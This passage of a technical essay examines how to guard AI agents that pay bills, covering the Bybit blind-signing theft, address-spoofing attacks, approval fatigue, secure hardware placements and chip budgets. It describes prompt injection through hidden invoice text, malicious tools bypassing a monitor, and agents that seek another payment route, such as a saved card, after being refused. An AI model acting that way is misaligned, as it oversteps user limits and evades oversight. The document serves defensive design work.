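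Sygnia, the security firm that Bybit hired, published its interim forensic report five days later. It found malicious code from the Safe website on the computers that staff had used to start and sign the transaction. Attackers had apparently planted the code in Safe's online storage on 19 February. The code became active only for transactions from Bybit's wallet and one other address, which was probably the attackers' test account. It changed the transaction during signing, while the website still showed the transfer the staff expected. Two minutes after the theft, someone replaced the files with clean versions. Sygnia found no sign that the attackers had broken into Bybit's own systems.

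The altered transaction made the wallet run the attackers' code with the wallet's full authority. This code replaced the wallet's program with one the attackers controlled, and they then emptied the wallet. The Ledger devices received the altered transaction but showed it as hashes. To check them, the signers would have had to calculate the hashes on a separate, clean computer and compare 64 characters for each. Approving a signature without seeing a readable version of what it authorises is called blind signing.

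Every key stayed in its chip during the theft, and every signature was valid. Requiring several signers didn't prevent the theft either, because they all relied on the same false website.

### Descriptions the device can trust

The wallet industry uses clear signing, in which the device decodes the transaction and shows its effect in words, such as "Send 180 USDC to this address" (USDC is a digital dollar). But an Ethereum transaction can call any function of any program, and its raw data contains only a code for the function and a row of numbers. So the device needs a descriptor for each type of transaction, which explains what the function does and how to display each number. In Ledger's system, application developers write, test and submit these descriptors.

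The display is only as reliable as the descriptor. Token amounts are stored as whole numbers, and the descriptor gives the number of decimal places. USDC uses six, so 180 USDC appears in the data as 180,000,000. A descriptor that wrongly gave eight would make the device show 1.80. If no descriptor exists, the device must refuse the transaction or fall back on blind signing.

The Bybit attackers gave their malicious function the same name and format as the standard function for transferring tokens. A device that used a careless descriptor and checked only the function would have shown a harmless-looking transfer of zero tokens. To warn the signers, it would have had to show that the wallet was about to run an unknown program with full control over the funds.

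Whoever writes or approves descriptors therefore joins the trusted computing base. A module that only pays bills avoids most of this problem, because it handles one type of order and its maker can build the description into the firmware. Each further job adds another description to check, and some documents, such as a thirty-page contract, are too long to read on a device the size of a bank card. The module can show the file's hash instead, but then the user is again signing without seeing what the document says.

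### How much a readable description helps

In *What I Sign Is Not What I See*, Qin and Duan (2026) measured the effect of better descriptions of signing requests. They recruited experienced cryptocurrency wallet users online and showed each six signing requests in a simulated wallet, with no real money involved. One group saw a copy of the ordinary MetaMask wallet, with raw data or technical fields. The other group saw the same screen with a plain-language summary, highlighted details and a coloured risk label.

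| Request | Signed with the ordinary screen | Signed with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Log in to a marketplace (safe) | 61.5% | 86.3% |
| Create a digital collectible (safe) | 57.7% | 92.2% |
| Let a program spend an unlimited amount (dangerous) | 36.5% | 9.8% |
| Phishing request (dangerous) | 32.7% | 17.7% |

Overall accuracy rose from 67.9% to 84.2%. With the explanations, users also signed more of the safe requests, so the improvement didn't come only from greater caution. They rated their mental effort at 42.6 on a standard workload scale, down from 67.8.

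Qin and Duan report a sample of 128, with 64 people in each group, but their percentages fit groups of 52 and 51. For example, 19 of 52 is 36.5%, and 5 of 51 is 9.8%. Some of their statistical tests also imply a total of 103 people, and they don't explain what happened to the other 25. With the smaller groups, the fall in unlimited approvals is very unlikely to be chance. The evidence of a fall for the phishing request is weaker, because a difference that large would occur about one time in thirteen even if the explanations had no effect.

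The results probably also overstate how well the method works. Participants mentioned the coloured labels most often, and the labels in the study matched the risk, so some people may have followed the colour without understanding the request. A real wallet will sometimes mislabel a request, and one participant thought a wrong explanation would be worse than none. Even with correct warnings, about one person in six signed the phishing request.

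An earlier survey by Qin and Duan is more encouraging for a payment module, which has to show the amount and the recipient. Of 50 wallet users, 78% said they checked the amount and 71% the recipient's address, while few looked at the technical fields.

### Checking part of an address

People who say they check an address rarely read all of it. In *EthClipper*, Ivanov and Yan (2021) built an attack that exploits this habit. An Ethereum address has 40 hexadecimal characters, and users of hardware wallets tended to check at most the first four and the last four. Malware on the computer waits until the user copies an address, then replaces it with an attacker's address that begins and ends with the same characters. The hardware wallet correctly displays the attacker's address, and the user approves it.

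The attacker finds similar addresses by generating random accounts. Each character has 16 possible values, so matching eight of them takes about 16⁸, or 4.3 billion, tries. The user may paste the address within seconds, so Ivanov and Yan prepared the accounts in advance. Storing one account for each combination of eight characters takes about 450 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk. They estimated that an attacker with ordinary PCs and network storage could match ten characters half the time. The makers of the wallets they tested, Trezor, Ledger and KeepKey, confirmed the danger.

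Bank transfers are less exposed to this trick because banks assign account numbers, and a thief can't open four billion accounts to get one that resembles the real payee's. But two accounts at the same bank can share a long run of digits, and a tired user may recognise only those. A module can reduce the need to compare digits. For an account on the list, it can show the name the user saved. For any other account, it can show "NEW PAYEE" before the number, which would alert the user even if the attacker's number matched every digit the user checks.

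### Approval fatigue

All of this depends on the user still paying attention. People who see many prompts start to approve them by habit, which security researchers call approval fatigue. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approved 93% of permission prompts. Refusing is therefore rare, and people are poor at spotting rare events in a long series of routine ones. The approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because if only one request in a thousand were harmful, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99.9% of them.

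*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents that damaged users' files. Human review was part of the problem in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, for example because it showed a command that started a script but not what the script would do. Some reports fall into both groups. Since all of these cases ended in damage, they can't be used to estimate how often approval works.

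Code review, where people have more time to think, also provides some evidence of habituation. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Their approval rate rose by 9.1 percentage points for GitHub's Copilot and 3.8 for Devin, but hardly changed for two other agents. Better code could explain part of the rise. Among people who had reviewed code from several agents, approval rates rose by similar amounts for three of the agents, which suggests that reviewers' habits played a role, but according to the paper this comparison rests on very little data.

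Experienced users may also be changing how they supervise. According to usage data in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), they turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt their agents more often. Watching and interrupting can work for code because the user can usually restore an earlier version. It is a poor substitute for approving a bank transfer beforehand, because the transfer may be irreversible by the time the user sees it.

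An attacker can exploit fatigue by asking repeatedly. If a user wrongly approves a harmful request with probability q, and each attempt is independent, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. At the 17.7% rate from Qin and Duan's phishing test, at least one of four attempts would succeed 54% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, because users become more careful when suspicious and less careful when tired. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated tired users in ten-task sessions where each prompt made the next approval more likely. The best policy for asking the user depended on the fatigue settings, which were assumed rather than measured.

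### Asking less often

In the same simulations, an agent doing harmless tasks on the AgentDojo benchmark triggered an average of 0.75 approval prompts per task. At that rate, a user who gave an agent twenty tasks a day would see fifteen prompts daily, or about 450 a month. That is too many to read carefully, so a personal module has to leave most requests to its rules. *Approve What, Exactly?* adds that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones concern the actions that matter.

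The user could set a threshold so that the module requests approval only for payments over 100 euros. Like a limit on single payments, a threshold has to be combined with a budget that limits total spending. In the simulations, splitting a payment into small pieces always succeeded without a budget and never succeeded with one.

Batching lets the user approve fifteen payments in one session, perhaps on Sunday evening, instead of being interrupted fifteen times. The module would show each payee and amount and then sign exactly that list. Because one bad line among fifteen is easy to miss, the module could put new payees first, followed by known payees whose bills have changed. It would have to store the last payment to each supplier, but it could then show "480 euros, last time 180". This would give the user a chance to catch an inflated invoice that the ordinary rules would allow.

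Some agents ask for approval of a whole plan instead of each step. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares this with three other ways to reduce prompts. "Always allow" buttons cause the least fatigue but gradually widen what the agent can do without asking. Automatic approval inside a sandbox is safe only if the sandbox is set up correctly. Screening by risk, in which software decides which actions need a person's approval, could provide both security and few prompts, but the paper found no production system that used it. Claude Code's newer Auto Mode comes close. For a payment module, such screening could run on the host and discard suspicious requests before they reach the user. It shouldn't be able to approve requests, because then an attacker would only have to fool the screening software.

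After the user approves a new payee, the module could wait a day before signing the first payment, so that the user has time to cancel. This would help someone who approved in a hurry because they received a message that their electricity was about to be cut off. It would also make some legitimate payments late. The module itself would have to remind the user about the pending payment, perhaps with a blinking light, since malware could delete an email.

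The module also needs a firm way to refuse requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that agents look for another route after a refusal. An agent that can't get a payment signed might try the credit card saved in the browser, or send the same request again with a slightly different amount. The module can block repeated requests to a payee the user has just rejected, but it can't stop the agent from using the card.

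## Where the secure core can sit: inside the main processor, beside it or in a separate device

Phones and laptops already contain hardware that can isolate keys and small programs from the operating system, so users might not need to carry another device. The module's key store and rule checker could run in a secure mode of the main processor, in an isolated virtual machine or on a security chip beside the processor. But in most of these places, the host still controls the screen on which the user approves a payment.

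### Isolating the agent or only the gate

A designer also has to choose whether the secure hardware holds the whole agent or only the gate, the small program that checks the agent's requests and signs the permitted ones.

Isolating the whole agent protects it from the host, so malware on the laptop can't read the agent's memory and copy the access tokens and private mail there. But the agent still has to open the invoice, and the instructions hidden in white text work just as well inside the secure hardware. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of such hardware for agents, points out that an injected agent can still leak protected data through its own answers and tool calls.

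Isolating the agent doesn't make it fit to enforce its own limits. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) notes that a language model in the trusted computing base gives only statistical guarantees.

The gate contains only exact comparisons and counters, so people can test it thoroughly. It protects the money but leaves the user's mail exposed on the host. A system can isolate both the agent and the gate, but they must run in separate compartments so that a bug in the agent's software doesn't expose the gate. Forough and colleagues found that the more practical designs protect the most valuable part of an agent rather than all of it. For an agent that pays bills, that part is the gate.

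### Four places for the gate

The table compares the placements for a gate that enforces the 500 euro limit.

| | Secure mode (Arm TrustZone) | Isolated virtual machine (Arm CCA, Intel TDX) | Security chip in the same device (Secure Enclave, StrongBox, TPM) | Separate device with a screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared with the host | Processor cores, caches and memory chips | Processor cores, caches and memory chips | Power and a data link, sometimes also silicon and memory chips | Only the cable or radio link |
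| Trusted computing base, besides the gate | Processor, firmware and the vendor's secure operating system | Processor, firmware and any operating system inside the virtual machine | The chip and its maker's firmware | The device's chips and firmware |
| Screen and buttons | Host, unless the phone's maker connects them to the secure mode | Host | Host, though Apple connects one button to its chip | The device |
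| Network | Host | Host | Host | Host |
| Can an outside developer add a rule checker? | Only with the maker's permission | Yes | Usually not | Depends on the maker |

The host controls the network wherever the secure core sits, so it can delay or drop a signed payment but not change it. A separate device could avoid this by having its own modem, but that would make the trusted computing base much larger.

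### A secure mode of the main processor

TrustZone, which most phones have, divides the processor between a normal world, where Android runs, and a secure world. The same cores switch between the two. Each memory access carries a bit that shows which world it came from, and the hardware blocks the normal world from secure memory.

To request a payment, the agent's software would put the order in shared memory and execute an instruction that switches the core to the secure world. The gate would copy the order into secure memory, check it, sign it and switch back.

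TrustZone can also give the secure world temporary control of the screen and touch panel. Google used this in Android Protected Confirmation, introduced in 2018 for phones whose makers supported it. An app passes a short text to the secure world, which displays it and signs it once the user confirms. If the text read "Pay 180 euros" and named the account, the bank could verify what the user had seen.

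The main obstacle is getting a gate into the secure world. Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues explain in *AgenTEE* (2026) that manufacturers use TrustZone mainly for small services of their own, such as authentication and copy protection, and that outside developers have limited access. The secure world's fixed share of memory is also too small for a whole agent. A gate would fit, but it would depend on the vendor's secure operating system, and researchers have repeatedly found serious flaws in such systems.

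### Isolated virtual machines

A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system. Normally the hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines, can read all of their memory. Arm CCA and Intel TDX use hardware to prevent this. Intel offers TDX in server processors, so CCA is more relevant to phones.

CCA calls a protected virtual machine a realm. The hypervisor still decides when a realm runs and how much memory it gets, but a small manager in the firmware checks every change that affects the realm's memory. Abdollahi and colleagues report that this manager has about 27,000 lines of code, compared with about 300,000 for the hypervisor, which the realm's owner no longer has to trust.

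The trusted computing base is larger than 27,000 lines, however, because it also includes the processor, the rest of the firmware and whatever runs inside the realm. Each of AgenTEE's realms runs a Linux kernel, which is far larger than the hypervisor that CCA excludes. A gate that only compares numbers could run without Linux.

The host can also tamper with any permanent storage a realm uses. Forough and colleagues warn that a host can return a protected virtual machine to an older state, so the gate would need a monotonic counter in another chip to protect its daily total.

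### AgenTEE: a whole agent in realms

AgenTEE, which Abdollahi and colleagues presented in April 2026, puts an agent's runtime, its model and the third-party applications it uses into separate realms. Each realm starts with publicly available software and sends its owner an attestation over an encrypted connection. After verifying the attestation, the owner sends the secret parts, such as the model's weights or the agent's code. The realms then exchange data through shared memory that the host can't read.

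The design mainly protects the companies that supply these parts. These companies trust neither one another nor the operating system on the user's phone. Abdollahi and colleagues assume that users do trust the operating system, because an ordinary app on it collects their requests and forwards them to the agent. If malware controlled the operating system, it could change "pay this invoice" to "pay this account", and the realms would process the altered request.

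To measure the overhead, Abdollahi and colleagues ran a chatbot and a travel planner with two small models. They compared the realms with ordinary virtual machines and ordinary programs on one operating system. The times are medians over nine queries.

| Agent and model | Ordinary programs | Ordinary virtual machines | Realms | Increase from programs to realms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, GPT-2 Medium | 93.5 s | 96.3 s | 98.3 s | 5.1% |
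| Chatbot, Llama 3.2 1B | 277.8 s | 284.9 s | 289.6 s | 4.2% |
| Travel planner, GPT-2 Medium | 163.8 s | 169.0 s | 170.8 s | 4.2% |
| Travel planner, Llama 3.2 1B | 462.3 s | 473.3 s | 485.2 s | 4.9% |

Abdollahi and colleagues report an overhead of less than 5.15%. They give 4.08% for the last row of their table, but the times they list imply 4.9%. Running virtual machines, rather than protecting them, accounted for about half or more of the extra time.

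Nobody sold processors with CCA in April, so these figures come from a prototype that runs CCA's software on a cheap development board without CCA hardware. Real memory protection might add more delay. In other research, Forough and colleagues, all three of whom also worked on AgenTEE, cite a 22% overhead for running a model on a device with CCA.

The absolute times are a bigger problem than the overhead. The chatbot, using a model of about one billion parameters, took almost five minutes to answer. Abdollahi and colleagues expect a modern phone to be much faster, and a planned extension would let realms use graphics and AI processors. So far, AgenTEE is evidence that isolating an agent slows it only slightly, but not that a phone can run a capable agent this way. The evaluation measured only speed, and the argument for AgenTEE's security is based on its design.

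### A security chip in the same device

Apple's Secure Enclave is a separate processor on the same chip as the main one. Android's StrongBox stores keys in a tamper-resistant security processor with its own memory. A TPM can be a separate chip, but some computers run it as firmware inside the main processor, which makes it more like a secure mode of that processor.

All of these can protect a key from a compromised kernel, but adding the rules is difficult. An app can create a key in the Secure Enclave and require Face ID before each use, but its developer can't install a program there that adds up the day's payments. If the user's face matched, the chip would sign a payment of 480 euros just as it would one of 180.

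A TPM can enforce one of the rules discussed earlier, the payload commitment. Its owner can restrict a key to signing only hashes that a second key has authorised. If the user kept the second key on another device, even an attacker with full control of the laptop couldn't get a payment signed that the user hadn't authorised. But the TPM can't read the amount in a payment order or keep a running total in euros, so it can't let the agent pay small bills without the user's approval.

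The host still controls the screen. On iPhones with Face ID, the user confirms an Apple Pay payment by double-pressing the side button, which connects directly to the Secure Enclave, so malware can't fake the press. But when an ordinary app requests a payment, a compromised operating system could still show the wrong amount.

### A separate device

Of the placements in the table, only a separate device combines the key, the rules and the approval screen without special support from the maker of the phone or laptop. Coldcard does this for bitcoin.

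This protection costs the user money and is inconvenient. The device has to stay connected while the agent works. If the agent runs on a remote server, the user needs a computer at home that passes requests to the device day and night.

The gate only has to be separate from the computer on which the agent runs, so a phone could act as the gate for an agent on a laptop. An app on the phone would check the rules, show the payment and sign with a key in the phone's security chip. Malware on the laptop could not control the phone's screen or rules. A phone is weaker than a dedicated device because its operating system would be part of the trusted computing base, but most people already own one. The protection from keeping the gate separate is lost if the user also lets an agent control the phone.

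### KNOX: a reference monitor on a server

If the agent runs on a server, the gate can run there too. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) describes such a system, built so that regulators could test agents without access to the models' weights. The system runs in a virtual machine that Intel TDX isolates from the server's operator. The models run on an NVIDIA H100, a data-centre processor that protects its own memory.

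KNOX uses two models, a planner and an executor. Before the agent opens any untrusted content, the planner reads the user's request and lists the tool calls the task should need. The executor then carries out the task and reads the untrusted content. Before each call, a reference monitor compares a hash of the call with the next entry on the list. It permits the call only if the tool, the parameters and the call's position in the list all match. The monitor also adds each decision to a chain of hashes. The hardware attests the last hash in the chain, so several regulators can check the whole run independently.

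Duddu and colleagues tested the monitor with three open models and 333 simulated tools from services such as Gmail and Slack. It blocked every tool call that departed from the list and none that followed it, which is what a correct hash comparison must do. Two other results are more informative:

- A malicious tool can bypass the monitor by making requests directly to the operating system from inside its own code. The monitor alone stopped 48% of these requests. Restrictions in the virtual machine's Linux kernel stopped the rest.
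- A language model judged whether disclosures complied with European and US privacy rules. It blocked all the forbidden disclosures by two of the agents, but only 81.8% of those by the third.

All the checks and attestations together added at most 0.42% to the running time. The percentage is so low partly because the checks took tens of milliseconds, while the agents' work took seconds or minutes because the models are slow. It excludes the overhead of running the models in protected hardware, which Duddu and colleagues estimate at less than 7% based on earlier benchmarks.

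A user's device could reuse the hash comparison and the chained log. Attesting a whole run once, instead of each action, would also suit a slow chip. The list of expected calls is harder to reuse because it has the same weakness as the payload commitment. The planner writes the list before anyone opens the invoice, so if the amount appears only in the invoice, the monitor would block even the honest payment. Duddu and colleagues accept such refusals because regulators, unlike a user who needs the bill paid, mainly need to know how often an agent departs from its plan.

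The protection against the host wouldn't fully carry over to a phone either. KNOX excludes physical attacks, which is easier to justify for a server in a locked data centre than for a phone that someone can steal. Duddu and colleagues write that other hardware, such as Arm CCA with a suitable graphics processor, could replace TDX and the H100. Phones don't contain such a graphics processor, although a gate without a language model wouldn't need one.

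A personal module should also isolate the gate from the agent more strictly than KNOX does. KNOX runs the planner, the executor and the monitor in the same virtual machine, so TDX protects them from the server but not from one another. If the white text led the agent to run code that exploited a bug in the virtual machine's kernel, the attacker could switch off the monitor. The hardware's attestation might not reveal this, because it records the software the virtual machine loaded at startup. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that attestation doesn't directly prove that the restrictions for each task were in force.

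### What platform companies offer for personal devices

Microsoft's main tool for containing agents on Windows is Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC). *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) reports that the company released a preview after its developer conference in June 2026 and made the product generally available in October. A developer or administrator lists the files and network addresses that the agent may use, and Windows enforces the list. Microsoft's announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, explains that "[a]n agent cannot be its own security authority," which is also the reason for using a hardware module.

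Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes several levels of isolation. Process isolation, which GitHub's coding agent already uses, restricts a program's access to files and the network while it runs in the user's environment. Session isolation gives the agent a separate Windows account and keeps it away from the user's desktop, clipboard and input devices. This would help protect approvals, because the agent couldn't click "Approve" in the user's session. OpenClaw's Windows version also runs in these isolation containers.

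Both levels depend on the Windows kernel, so they don't protect against an attacker who controls it. In June, Microsoft listed small virtual machines with hardware-backed isolation as a future addition. Visual Studio Magazine's *At Build 2026 Microsoft Sets Up Windows as an OS for AI* (2026) reports that the project's documentation at the time warned against treating any of its configurations as a security boundary. That warning applied to the preview, four months before the general release.

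Windows also has an agent workspace, which runs the agent in a separate session alongside the user's own. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* describes it as more efficient than a full virtual machine. Microsoft says it builds the workspace on security boundaries that it commits to defend, a stronger promise than it made for the MXC preview.

NVIDIA's OpenShell is an open-source runtime that gives each agent its own sandbox. On Windows it builds on MXC. NVIDIA describes it as an early preview and says its policy engine checks which program is acting, where it wants to connect, and the method and path of the request. A policy could presumably let an agent read a bank balance but not reach the bank's payment page. NVIDIA claims that a compromised agent can't override the policy or leak credentials, but this can hold only while the software that enforces the policy is intact.

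The payment rules are still needed alongside these containers, because a list of network addresses can permit a connection to the bank but can't distinguish a payment of 180 euros from one of 480. Christodorescu and colleagues describe this as a problem of choosing the right level for enforcement. In their example, rules about a browser agent's clicks and keystrokes are too brittle to be useful, so a system called ceLLMate checks the resulting web requests instead. For payments, the right level is the order the bank will carry out, which is what the module checks.

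Google's Android Virtualization Framework can run programs in virtual machines that Android's own kernel can't read. Abdollahi and colleagues note that this protection still depends on the Android hypervisor, which CCA would remove from the trusted computing base. A developer could use such a virtual machine to separate the gate from the agent, but the approval prompt would still need a screen that Android doesn't control.

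On Apple's devices, a developer can combine the app sandbox with keys in the Secure Enclave, but the confirmation prompts still depend on the operating system. To protect against a compromised host on any of these platforms, a user can run the agent in the platform's sandbox to limit its access to files, and keep the payment key and the 500 euro limit on another device.

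## What the chip needs and whether it can be built

A payment module needs very little memory by current standards, but many chips sold for storing keys can't serve as one, mostly because their makers don't let anyone else add a program.

### A budget for the invoice example

Suppose the user pays 100 suppliers and the module stores one rule for each. An international bank account number takes at most 34 bytes, one per character. Four bytes can hold any amount up to about 43 million euros, counted in cents, so the ceiling and the budget take eight bytes together. The maximum number of payments, the expiry time, the type of action and the currency take another ten, for a total of 52 bytes. With a checksum and some spare room, a rule fits in 64 bytes and the whole list in 6.4 kilobytes (kB).

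The running totals take even less space. A limit on any 24-hour period needs 25 hourly totals and a limit on any 30-day period needs 31 daily ones, so the two limits take 224 bytes. If every supplier had its own pair of limits, the totals would grow to 22.4 kB, more than three times the size of the rules.

The program's size is only an estimate. The module needs code for the USB link, the signatures, the display and the rules, plus a parser for each type of request. If it handles only bank payments, 100 kB is probably more than enough.

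| Part | Permanent memory | Working memory |
|---|---|---|
| 100 rules of 64 bytes | 6.4 kB | Almost none |
| 100 payee names of 32 bytes | 3.2 kB | Almost none |
| Running totals, shared by all payees | 0.2 kB | 0.2 kB |
| Keys and the latest hash of the log | Under 1 kB | Under 1 kB |
| Program (estimate) | 100 kB | 16 kB |
| Black-and-white screen, 128 by 64 pixels | None | 1 kB |
| Total | About 110 kB | About 18 kB |

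The log takes almost no space because the host can store the records. The module keeps only the latest hash in the chain.

A colour screen would affect memory use more than any rule would. A 240 by 240 pixel screen with two bytes per pixel needs 115 kB for one full image, although the module could use less by drawing one line at a time.

The module also needs a clock with its own battery, or one of the substitutes described earlier. Each new type of request, such as a website login or a software release, requires another parser and screen layout. These might take only a few kilobytes each, but the parser handles whatever a compromised host sends, so it needs the most careful testing.

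### Why a language model doesn't fit

A small language model has about one billion parameters. At four bits each, they take up 500 megabytes, about a thousand times the memory of a chip with 512 kB.

Putting the model in a separate memory chip wouldn't help much. The processor has to read all the model's parameters to produce each token. The next OpenTitan security chip, described below, is designed to read external memory at no more than about 24 megabytes a second, so reading them would take 21 seconds per token. Each token also requires about two billion operations, which would take almost six seconds on a 350 MHz processor that completed one operation per clock cycle. At that rate, the processor would work on a 500-token invoice for about 48 minutes before giving an answer.

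A model of eight million parameters would fit in four megabytes, but there is little reason to trust such a small model to judge whether a payment matches what the user wanted. A larger chip could run a better model, but the white text in the invoice could still mislead it.

### Which chips have room

Some secure elements are too small to hold even the rules. Infineon's *OPTIGA Trust M Datasheet* (2024) describes a chip with 10 kB of user memory, of which 4.5 kB can hold arbitrary data, enough for about 70 of the 100 rules. The bigger obstacle is that Infineon locks the chip's program before delivery, so a module's designer can't add a rule checker.

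TROPIC01, a secure element from the Czech company Tropic Square, has plenty of storage. Tropic Square's *TROPIC01* (2025), a draft data sheet, lists 238 kB for user data. But the chip has only 24 kB of memory for its running program, and it runs only firmware that Tropic Square has signed. (The company invites customers who want their own firmware to get in touch.)

As sold, TROPIC01 also can't check a payment. It supports two signature schemes. With ECDSA, it receives only a hash calculated by another chip. With EdDSA, it receives the whole message, up to 4,096 bytes, but its general-purpose processor can't read data being sent to the signing engine.

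A designer can get around this by pairing TROPIC01 with a microcontroller, a small computer on a single chip. The microcontroller parses the order, checks the rules, controls the screen and then requests a signature from TROPIC01. TROPIC01 signs only for a chip that holds one of up to four pairing keys, so malware on the laptop can't bypass the microcontroller by copying its messages. But the microcontroller becomes part of the trusted computing base, because anyone who takes it over can get any payment signed.

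The designer would also need to be careful with TROPIC01's 16 monotonic counters, which count down from a starting value, because the microcontroller can set them back to a higher one. The chip's owner can permanently forbid certain commands, and should forbid resetting the counter that protects the daily total.

STMicroelectronics' *STSAFE-J100* describes a chip that could hold both the key and the rules. The chip runs Java Card, which lets smart cards run small programs called applets, and has up to 88.6 kB of user memory. An applet can use the signature functions already on the chip, so it could be much smaller than 100 kB. The chip's data link is slow, but a 200-byte payment order would arrive in only about 20 milliseconds. Payments within the rules need no screen, so the applet could handle them alone. Payments outside the rules would need a second chip to drive the display, and the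 applet would depend on that chip to show the right amount.

Several newer microcontrollers have room for everything, including the screen. In bunniestudios' *Baochip-1x*, the hardware designer Andrew "bunnie" Huang describes a chip with protected key slots, one-way counters, and a memory management unit, which keeps programs out of one another's memory. A bug in the USB code would therefore not expose the signing code if the operating system separates the two correctly. Huang couldn't afford to have such a chip made on his own, so he added his processor to unused space on another company's design.

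OpenTitan is an open-source security chip design that Google and several partners developed over seven years. According to Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026), Nuvoton makes the first version, which is in Chromebooks that have been on sale since March. The chip's owner can take control of its firmware updates. Zephyr Project's *OpenTitan Earl Grey* lists 128 kB of working memory for the first version, about seven times the memory budget.

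ICENI, from SCI Semiconductor, is the first chip to use CHERIoT, a design that protects small programs from memory errors. Each memory address a program uses comes with limits on what the program may read or change there, and the hardware enforces them. If the parser tried to write past the end of a request, the chip would stop it. *ICENI on a development board* (CHERIoT, 2026), a post by a co-founder of the company, announced the first working chips in March. *Project Sunburst* (Ferris and Povey, 2025) listed planned versions with a range of memory sizes and a real-time clock, all subject to change.

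| Chip | Memory | Speed | Can the module's maker add a program? | Price and availability in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPTIGA Trust M | 10 kB for users | Not listed | No | Sold to device makers |
| STSAFE-J100 | Up to 88.6 kB for users | Not listed | Yes, as an applet | Sold to device makers |
| TROPIC01 | 16 kB working, 24 kB program, 238 kB storage | Not listed | Only with Tropic Square's signature | 5 euros for a sample, ready for volume production |
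| OpenTitan Earl Grey | 128 kB working | Not listed | Yes | In mass production, no public price |
| Baochip-1x | 2 MB working, 4 MB permanent | 350 MHz | Yes | $9.50 on a small board, orders paused |
| ICENI (planned versions) | 128 kB to 1 MB working, 256 kB to 2 MB permanent | Up to 250 MHz on the first chips | Yes | First chips in March, no public price |
| OpenTitan Earl Grey 2 | 192 kB working, 2 MB permanent | About 150 MHz | Yes | Still in design |

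The price for TROPIC01 comes from CyberSecTools' product directory entry, *Tropic Square TROPIC01*, and its production status from Tropic Square's *TROPIC01 Developer Zone*. Crowd Supply gives the price for the Baochip in *Dabao Evaluation Board for Baochip-1x* and says orders will resume once the next production run is confirmed. In *Dabao Boards Are En Route & New BIO Tools!*, bunnie (2026) told buyers that the first boards had left the factory on 26 June. He hoped to have bare chips with distributors by the end of the year.

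Nothing in this budget requires a chip that doesn't exist yet.

### How fast the module can sign

Sambrook and Sovio measured how long their system took to handle one signing request, using 2,048-bit RSA keys.

| | Software key store | TPM |
|---|---|---|
| Signature alone | About 1 ms | About 341 ms |
| Whole request, exact checks only | About 10 ms | About 350 ms |
| Whole request with the semantic judge | About 1,070 ms | About 1,410 ms |

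The exact checks took less than a millisecond each, so stricter rules would barely slow the module down. Signing took up nearly all of the TPM's time. The judge was slow even on a PC's graphics card, which is far more powerful than any chip in the module.

At 350 milliseconds per signature, the TPM could make almost three a second, but when Sambrook and Sovio had one agent sign repeatedly, the system completed only 0.44 a second and each request took 1.3 seconds on average. That average is close to the time they measured for the first signature in a new session, so the system may have been opening a new session for each request.

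Delays grew quickly as more agents shared the TPM. With 20 agents, requests took 31 seconds on average and 67 of 100 failed, nearly always because a session's permission expired while the agent waited for the chip. The software key store handled about 19 requests a second with the same number of agents. A family whose agents shared one module would need a queue that extends or renews permissions.

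Even the slower rate is fast enough for paying bills. Twenty payments a day would keep the chip busy for less than a minute. Users take several seconds to approve a payment anyway, so a 350-millisecond delay would hardly matter.

The module is too slow, however, to sign every web request. Signing 100 requests to load one web page would take 35 seconds at the best rate and almost four minutes at the measured rate. Signing the requests to read 1,000 files from a code repository would take between 6 and 38 minutes. The module could instead approve a temporary key on the host once and let that key sign the individual requests. This would be fast, but malware could use the key until it expired, and the module couldn't check what the key signed.

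A payment module may be faster than this TPM, because such chips usually produce elliptic-curve signatures faster than RSA signatures. Tropic Square's data sheet for the TROPIC01 still listed the timing figures as "TBD", so it doesn't show whether this is true.

### Memory that wears out

Every approved payment changes the running total, and permanent memory can be rewritten only a limited number of times. Microchip rates each byte of its ATSHA206A security chip for at least 100,000 writes at 25 °C. If the module saved its total in the same place 200 times a day, it would reach 100,000 writes in 500 days.

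Two hundred a day is a lot for bills alone but plausible for an agent that also logs in to websites. Other chips last longer. Microchip rates the ATECC608C for 400,000 writes, even at 85 °C, and STMicroelectronics' *STSAFE-A100* (2019) lists 500,000 at 25 °C.

The usual solution is wear levelling, in which the program writes to several memory locations in turn. If each location survives E writes and the module makes u writes a day across k locations, the memory lasts kE/u days.

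| Rated writes | One place, 200 writes a day | Sixteen places, 200 writes a day |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 500 days | 22 years |
| 400,000 | 5.5 years | 88 years |
| 500,000 | 6.8 years | 110 years |

Sixteen copies of the running totals take about 3.6 kB. Each copy also needs a number that shows which copy is newest and a checksum that reveals a failed write. If no copy has a valid checksum, the module should treat the allowance as spent.

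The counter that detects restored backups also wears out. If the chip's maker controls where the counter is stored, the designer may not be able to spread its writes, so its endurance rating can matter more than that of ordinary memory. Tropic Square's 2025 data sheet for TROPIC01 did not yet include the memory parameters.

An attacker could also wear out the memory on purpose. At 0.44 signatures a second, malware could request about 38,000 payments of one cent in a day. These would total only 380 euros, so the 500 euro limit wouldn't stop them. A place in memory rated for 100,000 writes would reach that number in less than three days, and sixteen places would last six weeks. A limit of 200 payments a day prevents this, but only if the module checks it before writing anything. The module should also record refused requests in groups, so that it doesn't write to memory for each one.

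### What a proof can establish

Testing can show that the module refuses a particular payment of 480 euros, but it can't cover every possible sequence of requests. Formal verification can, because people or programs write a mathematical proof that a system meets its specification for every possible input, and a computer checks each step.

The main claim about the spending limit is that P ≤ S ≤ B at all times, where B is the budget, S is the stored total and P is the sum of the payments the module has signed in the current period.

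1. At the start of the period, P and S are both zero.
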